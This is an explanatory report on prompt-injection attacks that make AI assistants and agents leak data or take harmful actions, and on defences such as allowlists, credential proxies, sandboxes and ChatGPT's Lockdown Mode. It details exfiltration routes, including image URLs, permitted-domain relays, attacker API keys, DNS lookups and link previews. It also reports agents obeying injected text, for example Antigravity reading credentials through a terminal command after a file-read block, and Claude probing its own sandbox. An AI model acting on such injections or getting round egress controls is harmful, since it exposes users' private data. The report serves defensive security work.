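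Reddy and Gujral suggest a signed media proxy, a server through which all images must pass. If the application signs only the addresses it has chosen itself and the proxy refuses the rest, an attacker can make the model write an address but can't produce a valid signature. This would be a stronger defence because it wouldn't depend on recognising attacks, but it only works if the application doesn't sign whatever the model writes. The drawback is that Copilot could no longer display every picture it mentioned.

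Reddy and Gujral also rate eight kinds of defence against each part of EchoLeak. They expect only four to stop the zero-click leak: a list of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, a signed proxy and human review. The first three control the request that carries the data. The ratings are based on reasoning, not experiments. The rating for a strict policy presumably assumes that no permitted site relays requests elsewhere, since Copilot already had a content security policy and it didn't stop the leak.

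When an attack leaks data through an image in Copilot's answer, the best place for a fix is close to the image request. That fix would not have stopped the other three attacks, because Copilot's own fetching tool made the request in Reprompt and CoSnitch, and Teams or Outlook made it in the Cowork leak. Each of these routes needs its own control, or all of them need to use a common one.

### What Microsoft changed

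Microsoft has not made clear which of SearchLeak's weaknesses it fixed. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, rates the flaw as critical, states that nobody had exploited it, and describes it as "fully mitigated" with no customer action needed. It classifies the flaw as a command injection, which could suggest that Microsoft regards the prompt in the link as the main problem, but the classification does not show how Microsoft fixed it. Microsoft may have stopped running prompts from links, moved the filter, closed the relay, or done all three.

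If Microsoft changed only how Copilot handles links, an injected email might still be able to exploit the late filter and the Bing relay. Customers can't tell from the advisory whether it could, but they could find out by testing the product.

CoSnitch has the same classification, according to Lutra Security's *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), and how Microsoft fixed it is equally unclear. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* speculates that Microsoft told Copilot not to explain how its guardrails work. Such an instruction would make the next flaw harder to find, but it would not stop an attacker who already knew about this one.

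Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began to strip the alternative forms of link, along with embedded images, from outside content before the model reads it. This made the original attack harder to repeat. But Bing was on the allowlist that Ravia printed in 2025, and it was still there when Varonis attacked the search page. Either Microsoft did not check all the permitted domains for relays, or it missed the one in Bing, which is among Bing's best-known features.

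The prompts in links suggest a similar gap between products. Microsoft had known about them in Copilot Personal since August 2025. Varonis was surprised to find that they also worked in the business version, which was supposed to have additional safeguards. The full Reprompt attack, which starts with such a prompt, did not affect business customers.

Microsoft therefore fell short of its stated aim of blocking variants. Its fixes did not always extend to other products and routes. Reprompt, for example, affected a different product from EchoLeak and sent data out by a different route. For that reason, The Next Web isn't quite right to say that each disclosure bypassed protections the previous fix was supposed to establish.

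The blocks also seem to have helped. The simplest image leak, in which the browser contacts the attacker's server directly, failed against the targets of both EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Ravia's team had to search Microsoft's own services for a relay, and the first one it found needed the victim's cooperation. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, the company could fix EchoLeak and SearchLeak for all its customers at once, and it did so before the researchers published them. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that Varonis had demonstrated SearchLeak only as a proof of concept and had not observed a real attack.

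## Permitted destinations that carried data out

Domain allowlists are a popular form of egress control because they are easy to write and enforce. The system only compares the host name in each outgoing request, such as docs.google.com, with the list. In SearchLeak, the permitted domain Bing passed the data on to the attacker's server. Attackers often don't need a relay like this. Many permitted sites let anyone open an account, create a form or publish a page, so data can reach the attacker without leaving the permitted domain.

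Suppose Dana's firm lets her assistant contact only a few domains, including Google's document site, where customers share building plans. The stranger can create a form on that site and have the assistant submit the bank details to it. The request passes the check because the host name is on the list.

### Claude Cowork: an upload to the attacker's account

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own. The virtual machine can connect to only a few domains. One of them hosts Anthropic's API, the interface through which software uses Claude, and Cowork can't work without it.

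Two days after Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how to steal files through that address. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a Word file that posed as a skill. The Word file contained hidden instructions for Claude to upload the largest document to Anthropic's file storage using the attacker's key, a password for software. Because the key belonged to the attacker's account, the document went there. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 also sent out customer records in a separate test.

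Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product in October 2025. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that the default network setting for Claude's code runner was called "Package managers only", after the services programmers download software from. The list of permitted domains was short and public, but its first entry was Anthropic's API. Each upload to it could carry up to 30 megabytes, whereas ZombieAgent got one character out of ChatGPT per request. Anthropic closed the report as out of scope within an hour and said five days later that this had been a mistake. It had still not fixed the flaw when it released Cowork.

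Rehberger suggested letting the code runner communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic eventually did something very similar in Cowork. A proxy, a program that other programs' traffic has to pass through, now checks requests to Anthropic's interface. It rejects any that don't carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so the attacker's key no longer works. It also blocks headers that could turn Anthropic's server into a relay by making it fetch something from elsewhere. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of other customers.

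Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain also permits every function an agent can reach there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations.

### Forms, request logs and download counts

The email program Superhuman had a content security policy that blocked images from most sites but allowed them from docs.google.com. An image request to that domain can send data out as well as retrieve a picture, because Google Forms is on the same domain and accepts answers written into a web address. When the browser requests such an address to load a supposed image, Google records the answers and the form's owner can read them.

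PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how a prompt injection in one unopened email could send data out through a permitted destination. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the injection made the assistant write an image address that contained text from other messages. One answer leaked the full contents of several emails, and another leaked parts of more than 40.

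PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first patch on Tuesday. An attacker who found the form blocked could have used the assistant's web search, which could open any address. Data could also leave through a related product, Superhuman Go, which loaded images directly from an attacker's server.

The Google Forms route worked again in April 2026, against OpenAI's agent Codex. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* reports that Codex leaked the full text of emails it was sorting and that OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

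The agent in Google's code editor, Antigravity, can use a browser. The browser's default allowlist included Webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. Google may have listed the site because programmers use it for testing, but the entry is hard to defend because the site is designed to record whatever visitors send.

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack in which hidden text in an online programming guide made the agent collect code and cloud credentials, add them to a Webhook.site address and open that address. A default setting that should have kept the agent away from the credentials stopped its file reader from opening the file, but the agent displayed the file with a terminal command instead.

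Most users would have lost little if Webhook.site had been removed from the list, but PromptArmor found three other leaks that didn't need the browser. It published its findings in November 2025 without first reporting them to Google, because Google already warned users about data exfiltration. Willison adds in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that Google listed such leaks as known issues it was working to fix, so they did not qualify for a bug bounty.

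An attacker may not need to see the agent's requests to receive the data. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code that let it open any page on Hugging Face without asking the user. Anyone can publish AI models on Hugging Face, and the site counts how often they are downloaded. An injection could make Claude Code request files from the attacker's repositories, and the attacker could read the stolen data from the download counts. With 20 repositories, the attacker could receive 20 yes-or-no answers, enough for a six-digit login code if nobody else downloaded the files. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* attributes the flaw to approving the domain without restricting the path, the part of an address after the host name. The flaw affected versions up to 2.1.162.

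### ForcedLeak: a domain that had expired

Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies build agents that work with their customer records. Companies also use Salesforce's web forms to collect details of potential customers, so strangers can add text to those records. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes how the security company Noma exploited this in 2025. Noma submitted a form containing instructions for the agent. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the entry, it collected email addresses from other records and put them in the address of an image.

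Salesforce had a content security policy against such images, but the policy still permitted a Salesforce domain whose registration had expired. Willison reports that Noma's researchers registered the domain and received the data on their own server. The entry was presumably safe when Salesforce added it, but it became unsafe when Salesforce stopped renewing the domain, even though nobody had changed the list.

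Salesforce regained the domain and introduced a further check. From 8 September 2025, agents could use only outside addresses that a customer's administrators had approved, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. This is stricter than one list for all customers, but administrators may not know everything a domain can do when they approve it. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives docs.google.com, the domain that carried data out of Superhuman, as an example of an address to add. An administrator who follows the example also approves every Google form, though any leak from Agentforce Coworker would depend on whether it loads images from addresses the model writes.

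In 2026, researchers again extracted data from Agentforce through prompt injection, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026). Claw Times reports that Salesforce responded by requiring human confirmation by default when agents take actions by email. This suggests that the data left by email, a route that a list of trusted web addresses would not have blocked.

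### GitHub: private data in a public pull request

GitHub stores code in public and private repositories. Its connector lets an agent work with a user's repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack in which someone posts a bug report with hidden instructions in a user's public repository. When the user asks the agent to look at the open reports, the agent reads the instructions, collects information from the user's private repositories, and puts it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository, where anyone can read it. In the test, Claude Opus 4 published the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

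A list of allowed domains would not have stopped this attack, though none was in place. Reading the private repositories and writing to the public one both use GitHub, so a list that allows the first also allows the second. The user's permissions allowed both too, because the user owned all the repositories.

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem with changes to its server alone, and recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. That rule would have stopped the attack regardless of how the bug report was worded. It would also block legitimate work that involves two repositories, and it would not stop an agent from publishing something it had read in the user's email. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces rules of this kind.

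In August, GitHub (2025) announced that the connector would scan what agents send to public repositories and block calls containing secrets such as passwords, though users can usually override the block. A scanner for such secrets would probably not have detected a salary or a plan to move abroad.

In December, GitHub (2025) added an optional lockdown mode that restricts the agent's input instead. In public repositories, the agent then sees only contributions from people who have permission to change the code. This would keep strangers' malicious reports from reaching the model, but it would also block their genuine ones, which is a serious loss for a project that wants an agent to sort reports from the public.

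### What a domain name leaves out

A domain name identifies a website, but not who owns a particular account, storage space or form on it. The domain can also change owners, as Salesforce's did. For each case, the table shows what determined who received the data, and a better rule would have to check this.

| Case | Permitted destination | Apparent assumption | What determined the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
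| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's interface | Uploads go to the user's account | The key sent with the request |
| Superhuman | Google's document domain | Image requests only retrieve pictures | The form's identifier in the address |
| Antigravity | Webhook.site | A testing site is harmless | The page's identifier in the address |
| Agentforce | An old Salesforce domain | Salesforce still owns the domain | The domain's registration |
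| GitHub connector | All the user's repositories | Everything the user may access can be mixed | The repository named in the tool call |

Willison had called finding domains that can't carry data out "a tricky proposition". These cases show why, since an attacker could use any feature that stores, forwards or counts something to get data out.

### Name lookups from code sandboxes

Data can also leave through the domain name system (DNS), as it did from the environment where ChatGPT runs code. If no nearby server has stored the answer to a lookup, the lookup goes to a name server chosen by the domain's owner. The owner can therefore receive data that another computer puts at the front of the domain's name. The data arrives with the lookup, even if a proxy then blocks the connection.

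Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how this worked against Anthropic's coding agent in 2025. Claude Code asked the user before running most commands, but not before running those Anthropic considered safe. These included ping, which tests whether another computer responds, and three commands that look up domain names. Text hidden in a source file could make Claude ping a domain name that contained a secret key. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, attributes it to an overly broad allowlist of safe commands.

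Claude refused Rehberger's attempts to make it contact domains well known for security testing, but it contacted an ordinary domain of his without objecting. The refusals seem to have depended on recognising a suspicious domain name, which a real attacker would avoid. Rehberger proposed removing the four commands from the list, and Anthropic fixed the flaw within 11 days.

Hosted code runners, which run a model's code on the vendor's servers, have had the same weakness. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* describes an attack on Claude's code runner that began with a document in Google Drive. The document looked like a company policy and contained instructions for Claude to test whether its sandbox blocked outside connections. Claude tried to connect to an address with part of the user's conversation in its name. The web proxy refused the connection, but the DNS lookup for the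 address had already carried that text out of the sandbox.

Zenity reported the flaw in November 2025 and confirmed on 12 December that Anthropic had fixed it. By May 2026 a newer release had reintroduced it. DNS replies can contain text, so this time Zenity also sent data into the sandbox. It used a file that ran hostile code when Claude opened it. The code made the sandbox request commands through DNS, run them and send back the results. An attacker could therefore operate the sandbox remotely, even though it appeared to have no internet access.

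Anthropic treated the second report as a duplicate because another researcher had already reported the reopened channel. It argued that blocking outgoing lookups would stop both uses, which is right, because the sandbox gets a reply only if it sends a lookup. The return of the flaw is more worrying than the new use. A simple automatic test could have caught the flaw before release by having the sandbox try to look up a name on a server Anthropic controls.

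### Link previews in chat applications

People increasingly talk to agents through chat applications such as Slack and Telegram, which often request linked pages to show a preview with a title and picture. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that an injection can make an agent write a link whose address contains private data, and the preview request sends that data to the attacker before the user clicks anything.

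The agent's network rules may not stop data from leaking through a link preview if the chat application fetches the preview. The agent only has to send a message to Telegram, which it must be allowed to do to answer the user, and the chat application then contacts the attacker's site. In the *Silent Egress* tests, by contrast, the agent itself requested the previews, so an allowlist on its connections could stop them.

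PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through chat applications, was exposed in its default Telegram configuration. Users can turn off link previews with one setting, and lose only a small convenience. PromptArmor would like chat applications to offer this setting for individual chats, so that people could keep previews of links from friends. Removing unapproved links from the agent's messages would also work, and would protect users who might click them.

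### Rules about paths and accounts

A rule that matches the URL path as well as the domain could have allowed Google's documents but blocked its forms, or allowed a few trusted Hugging Face repositories but blocked those of strangers. Allowing only GET requests, which are meant to retrieve data rather than send it, would have helped less, because the Google form accepted answers through a GET request and a Hugging Face download is itself a GET request.

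Path rules would not have stopped the Cowork leak if uploads to every customer's account used the same path, so Anthropic had to check the token. Similarly, the GitHub connector needed a rule about repositories, applied to the tool call.

To check a path or a key, a proxy has to read the request, which is normally encrypted. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that its sandbox proxy by default checks only the host name that the program supplies and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic. Code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach an unlisted site by presenting the name of a permitted one, a technique called domain fronting. For developers who need a stronger guarantee, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

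Such a proxy can read everything the agent sends, including passwords, so a flaw in it could be serious. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products had been dependable but its custom allowlist proxy had failed. Claude Code's network sandbox also had a flaw for about five months, until March 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*.

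### Proxies that supply the credentials

Several companies keep credentials outside the sandbox, so that the agent never has them and can't leak them, and let a proxy add them to approved requests. Docker's *Credentials* describes how this works in Docker's sandboxes. The user stores a key on the host computer, the agent sends a request without it, and the proxy recognises the destination's domain and adds the key. OpenAI recommends a similar arrangement to developers who build agents with its tools.

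Anthropic combines this with an allowlist in the sandboxes it uses for Claude's sessions in chat channels. If a request matches a rule for a credential, the proxy adds the credential and sends the request. If the request matches only the allowlist, the proxy sends it without a credential. The proxy blocks all other requests. Administrators can limit a credential to one host, to paths with a certain prefix, or to read-only requests.

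Having a proxy add the credentials protects them, but not necessarily the other data. A proxy that adds a key for the user's whole GitHub account would still let an agent copy a private file into a public repository. And if a domain is on the plain allowlist, an attacker might be able to supply their own key, as in Cowork. The proxy has to replace or reject any key it didn't issue.

### Sandboxes without a network

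To close the DNS route, the sandbox can pass each site's name to the proxy, which looks it up only after checking the list. The operating system or virtual machine has to block code in the sandbox from sending its own lookups, because hostile code will ignore a setting that merely tells programs to use the proxy.

Code that needs nothing from outside can more simply run with no network access at all. Claude Code's optional sandbox denies network access by default and lets the agent write only in its own workspace. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could do more without asking. A strict limit can therefore make an agent more convenient to use if the task fits within it. A programmer who needs a new software package has to open a connection or install the package beforehand.

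Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies that use Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't see inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as monitoring the agent live.

Cutting off the sandbox's network leaves the agent's other tools connected. The Cloud Security Alliance says Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass its egress controls, and recommends disabling web search unless the user needs it. A connector to GitHub or email can also send data out, so it needs its own limits.

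If an agent needs both network access and credentials, Willison advises limiting the damage that stolen credentials could do. For example, a coding agent can use keys for a test account with a strict spending limit, so anyone who steals them can't reach the live system or run up a large bill.

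## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: the strategy as a product

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, is the clearest example of a vendor turning the strategy of blocking an attack's last step into a product. It goes further than isolating a code sandbox by disabling or limiting most of the features that contact the outside world. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says the setting is meant to help prevent "the final stage of data exfiltration" and warns that it does not keep injections out of the text ChatGPT reads.

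OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. It intended the mode for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. On 4 June it began offering the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to companies that manage their own ChatGPT Business subscriptions. In December 2026 the mode was still optional.

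OpenAI's description of the mode has become more cautious. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes OpenAI's original explanation that the mode worked by "deterministically preventing outbound network requests". By 5 June, OpenAI promised only to limit such requests. The newer wording is more accurate because ordinary code can reliably switch off a tool, but this prevents all outbound requests only if no other feature can make them.

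### Which exits it closes

The table shows what Lockdown Mode does to each feature and which route for leaking data this closes. Canvas is a part of ChatGPT for editing documents and code, and Agent Mode lets ChatGPT operate websites for the user.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Exit this closes |
|---|---|---|
| Live web browsing | ChatGPT reads only saved copies of pages | Requests to an attacker's site |
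| Web images | ChatGPT does not fetch images from the web and may not display any in its answers | Private data in a picture's address, sent directly or through a relay |
| Deep Research | Off | Addresses the agent opens during a research task, as in ShadowLeak |
| Agent Mode | Off | Forms, messages and orders on websites |
| Network access from Canvas | Users can't approve it | Connections that generated code opens |
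| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse | Private data in a download address or in the choice of files |
| Connected apps, on personal and self-serve Business accounts | The mode blocks live access and write actions that conflict with its protections | Emails, posts and shared files that an attacker can read |

The browsing rule is stricter than OpenAI's public-index check, because the attacker's server receives no request. This works only if ChatGPT never fetches a page missing from its store, and OpenAI says no live requests leave its network. But search results may be out of date or unavailable.

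Users can normally approve network access for code that ChatGPT has written in Canvas. Lockdown Mode removes that option. Since people approve nearly every permission prompt they see, this probably protects them better than another warning would.

Suppose Dana's firm has a self-serve Business account and she turns on Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can't read her mailbox live, so the stranger's email doesn't reach it unless she uploads her messages as files. If she does, the hidden lines may still cause the model to write an image URL containing her account numbers, but ChatGPT won't request the image.

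### What it leaves unchanged

Lockdown Mode does not block all connections to the internet and external services, although The Decoder reported that it did. A prompt injection in a saved web page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. The mode also does not change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing, or whether OpenAI may use conversations to train its models.

Memory could be a problem because personal users can turn the mode off for a single chat. If ChatGPT has remembered something private from a protected chat, an injection in an unprotected one might extract it. An injection might also plant an instruction in memory during a protected chat that takes effect later, as Babo's attack did between ordinary conversations. OpenAI doesn't say whether it has a safeguard against either.

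Lockdown Mode does not change the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers control that access through a separate setting, where they can list permitted domains and types of request. OpenAI labels this setting "Elevated Risk", as it does some features in ChatGPT and its Atlas browser, and plans to remove a label once safeguards have made the feature safe enough for general use. The label only informs users, and someone who turns on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT could still lose data through Codex, as in the Google Forms leak.

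In managed workspaces, such as those of large companies and universities, administrators choose which connected apps members can use in Lockdown Mode, and which actions within each app. OpenAI doesn't disable every app automatically because some organisations can't do essential work without them. If one of a member's roles permits a feature and their Lockdown Mode role restricts it, the restriction applies, so adding another role doesn't weaken the protection.

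### How OpenAI ranks app actions

OpenAI advises these administrators to judge each action by its risk of leaking data. For write actions in trusted apps, the rating depends on whether an attacker could see what the action changes. If administrators can't confirm that the change is hidden from attackers, OpenAI rates the action as high risk and recommends leaving it off. If they are confident that only trusted people can see the change, the risk is medium.

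Saving a draft in Dana's own mailbox would be a medium-risk action, because only she can see the draft. Sending an email would be high risk, because the recipient could be anyone. The GitHub leak would also be high risk, because anyone could read the pull request.

OpenAI rates none of the actions as low risk. Any action in an untrusted app is high risk, even if it only reads data. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the request goes to whoever runs the app, and a search query can contain private data. Reading from a trusted app is medium risk because it changes nothing but can supply data for another action to leak. Sources that an administrator has indexed in advance get the same rating. Searching an index avoids some live requests, but the results can still expose sensitive information.

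This ranking is more useful than a list of domains because it accounts for who receives the data. But administrators can misjudge visibility. Copilot Cowork's messages to the user's own inbox would have looked private, but opening one could send data to an attacker through an image. Reading can also have visible effects, as when Claude Code downloaded files from Hugging Face and changed their public download counts.

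The same action can also be private or public depending on how the model uses it. An entry in Dana's calendar is visible only to her unless the model invites a stranger to the meeting. An administrator who can only allow or forbid all calendar entries should therefore rate the action by the most visible result it could have. This is safer, but it rules out many harmless uses.

### The cost, and who should pay it

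According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful in Lockdown Mode. Personal users also lose some connected services, including shopping agents and a feature for managing finances. They can't use the mode with Developer Mode, a setting for people who connect their own tools to ChatGPT.

How much this matters depends on what someone uses ChatGPT for. A lawyer who uploads contracts and asks for summaries loses very little. Someone who wants ChatGPT to compare today's train fares and buy a ticket can't use it for that, because the task requires live information and a purchase on an outside website. So Willison's argument that exfiltration is the easiest leg of the trifecta to restrict is much stronger for an assistant that answers questions than for an agent that takes actions.

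Managed workspaces can lose fewer features. An administrator at a larger firm could let the assistant read email but not send it, which would be enough for a morning summary. Personal users have no comparable control over each action, though they can turn the mode off for one chat. That is more convenient, but they have to recognise which chats are risky.

OpenAI said in February that most users do not need Lockdown Mode. In *OpenAI Help*, Willison (2026) quotes a similar view from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. Stuckey recommends the mode for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle, and thinks the loss of features is worthwhile for them.

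Willison thought the mode looked "really good". He particularly liked that its rules are deterministic and not evaluated by an AI system, which an attacker could manipulate. No wording in an email can make ChatGPT use Agent Mode if ordinary code has switched it off.

Willison also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against determined attempts to steal data. The existence of an optional mode doesn't prove this, since a company might add one to a system that was already strong. But OpenAI's explanation supports him, because the company says it disables some features entirely in this mode when it can't give strong deterministic guarantees of data safety for them. Most users still have those features turned on. They also have other protections, including the index check and the model's training, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean an attack would usually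 succeed.

### Check Point's bypass

Lockdown Mode has had one documented bypass, which Check Point published on 5 November 2026. The bypass used HTML previews, which display web code from a chat as a working page (The Hacker News, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026). OpenAI added the previews in the same month it announced Lockdown Mode, but did not include them in its list of restricted features (Brinsa, *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, 2026). They were still not on the list in December.

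OpenAI ran the preview page inside nested frames, which kept it away from ChatGPT's cookies and stored data. ChatGPT also replaced the page's function for opening a new window with one that asked the user first. But the frames' browser permissions still allowed the page to open new windows that escaped the frames' restrictions. Code in the preview could create another frame and use that frame's unmodified window-opening function to open a window outside both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode.

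The approval check failed because it covered only one copy of the function, and the hostile code could obtain another. According to Duggan (2026), *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, OpenAI fixed the flaw by removing both permissions from the outer frame. This is a stronger control because the browser now blocks the window, whichever copy of the function the code uses. When Check Point retried the attack, it no longer worked. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the change on its servers, so users did not have to install anything.

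The attack was most serious in ChatGPT Classic, a desktop app, where the window could open without a click. Check Point built a malicious custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. It sent the conversation to the researchers' server while the victim chatted with it. In a web browser, the victim first had to click inside the preview. The researchers also used the flaw to show a fake ChatGPT update and a fake login page, which could have led to malware or stolen passwords.

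OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, seven weeks before Check Point published it. Check Point reported no real attacks. Duggan notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the gap existed or how many people had Lockdown Mode on.

The previews had another serious flaw, which Parameter Labs described a week before Check Point's disclosure. An attacker could share a ChatGPT conversation containing malicious code, and one click on its preview could give the attacker control of the victim's account. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were different but affected the same component.

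Check Point's attack used none of the features OpenAI had disabled. The weakness was that Lockdown Mode restricts a list of features and leaves any feature not on the list available. An allowlist would instead keep each new feature off until someone had checked it. That would delay new features for Lockdown Mode users, but they have already agreed to give up features for security.

Limiting the desktop app's connections might also have stopped the version that needed no click. That limit would be harder to apply in an ordinary browser, where OpenAI doesn't control a separate window's connections once it opens. OpenAI's fix prevents the window from opening, which works in both the app and the browser.

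Other leaks raise doubts about where the boundary lies. OpenAI closed the DNS route out of ChatGPT's code environment a week after announcing Lockdown Mode. The mode still lets ChatGPT analyse uploaded files, which can involve running code, so it may not have protected its first users from that flaw. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* describes another channel, found by Check Point, that ran between ChatGPT accounts through an internal server OpenAI has since retired. It is unclear whether this channel worked with Lockdown Mode on, but stopping requests from leaving OpenAI's network would not have blocked it, because the attacker could receive the data through an account inside that network.

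## Attacks that do harm without sending data out

Most of the controls described so far limit where an agent can send data. They don't stop an attacker who wants the agent to delete files, open a window, make a payment or give a false answer. If attackers can easily switch to goals like these, a vendor that blocks every way of sending data out may change the kind of harm its users suffer without making them much safer.

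### How ransomware gangs changed the last step

Early ransomware encrypted a victim's files, and the gang behind it sold the key. An organisation with good backups could restore its files and refuse to pay. In November 2019 a gang called Maze demanded about $2.3 million from Allied Universal, an American security company. When the company missed the deadline, Maze published about 700 megabytes of files that it had copied before encrypting the originals. Other gangs adopted the method. Coveware, which negotiates with gangs on behalf of victims, reported that 70% of its cases in the last quarter of 2020 included a threat to publish stolen data, up from about half in the previous quarter.

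The change took the gangs little extra work, because they had already broken into the network and found the valuable files. Similarly, an attacker who has hijacked an agent can tell it to delete files as easily as to send them.

The comparison with ransomware has limits. The gangs wanted money throughout, and publication was a new way to get it. A spy who wants a company's designs gains nothing by deleting them, so blocking exfiltration defeats that attacker. A gang that controls much of a network can choose from almost any action, whereas someone who hijacks an agent has only the agent's tools and permissions, and the agent's designer can remove some harmful actions in advance. The shift in ransomware appears in real extortion cases, but there is no comparable record of attackers moving from theft to destruction because an AI vendor blocked exfiltration, and none of the cases below happened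 that way.

### Another route or another outcome

When a defender blocks the last step, an attacker may find another route to the same outcome. For example, after ChatGPT stopped modifying web addresses, Babo spelled out the data with ready-made ones. An attacker may also pursue a different outcome, such as deleting a mailbox instead of copying it.

When an attacker finds another route for sending data out, closing that exit is a reasonable response. This may take many rounds, but every such route has to carry data from the system to the attacker, so a single gate could in principle cover them all. Closing exits doesn't stop an attack that does harm without sending data out, such as one that deletes Dana's invoices. In an attack graph, the exits form a cut between the private data and the attacker, and the path to the deletion doesn't cross that cut.

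Harmful outcomes are also harder to list than the ways data can leave a system. A network monitor can look for outgoing data, but deleting an invoice, paying one twice and misreporting one have nothing in common except that Dana didn't want them.

### Amazon Q: a prompt to delete everything

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor VS Code. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installations. A hacker claimed to have submitted a change to the extension's public code repository on 13 July 2025 and received administrator credentials as a result. The hacker then added a destructive prompt, which Amazon included in version 1.84.0, released on 17 July.

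The prompt directed the assistant to delete the user's local files and, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the storage, servers and user accounts in the user's Amazon cloud.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the compromise to an access token in the build system with overly broad permissions. An attacker used the token to commit code, which the release process then included automatically. The code reached users, but a syntax error kept it from running. Amazon revoked the credentials and released a clean version, 1.85.0.

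SC Media also reports the hacker's claim that the defect was deliberate. In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the hacker says the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" and claims to have had enough access to do much more damage. No security control stopped the prompt from running, whether or not the defect was deliberate.

Egress control would not have helped. Deleting local files uses no network, and the commands to delete cloud resources would have gone to Amazon's cloud, which programmers who use it have to allow. A scanner for hostile web pages and emails would probably have missed the prompt too, because the prompt arrived as part of the assistant's own software. A build-system token with narrower permissions would have kept the prompt out of the release. Users' best protection would have been to run the assistant in a sandbox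 where it could write only to the current project, with cloud credentials that didn't allow deletion.

### Gemini: opening a window through a calendar invitation

The calendar attack that made Google's assistant start a Zoom video was one of 14 scenarios in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025). The researchers also used calendar invitations to open the windows, switch on the boiler and turn on the lights in a flat. Eight of the scenarios, including these three, work without any private data reaching the attacker.

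Google had tried to prevent this kind of attack. Gemini uses separate agents for the calendar, the home and other services, and only a central model can start them, so the calendar agent could not call the home agent directly. But the calendar agent passed the title of the malicious invitation to the central model in its output. The title contained instructions to wait until the user typed something like "thanks". When the user did, the central model called the home agent as if the user had requested it.

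The final step was a command to a device through Google's own smart-home service, so a rule on web addresses would not have affected it. Such a rule could have stopped two other scenarios, in which the assistant put meeting titles or an email's subject in a web address and opened it.

Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of each scenario with a method adapted from a car-industry security standard. They rated deleting a calendar event as a medium risk and opening the windows as a critical one, because someone could then take pictures of the user at home. They rated the harm from a burglar climbing in one step lower, as severe. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded with more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers for injected text.

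Asking the user to confirm is a good safeguard when an assistant is about to open a window. People rarely ask an assistant to do this, so the question should get more attention than the permission prompts that users of coding agents approve almost automatically. The researchers also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, a notice after each action and a button to reverse it. These are less reliable for windows, because a user who is out may miss the countdown, and a burglar may already be inside by the time the window is closed.

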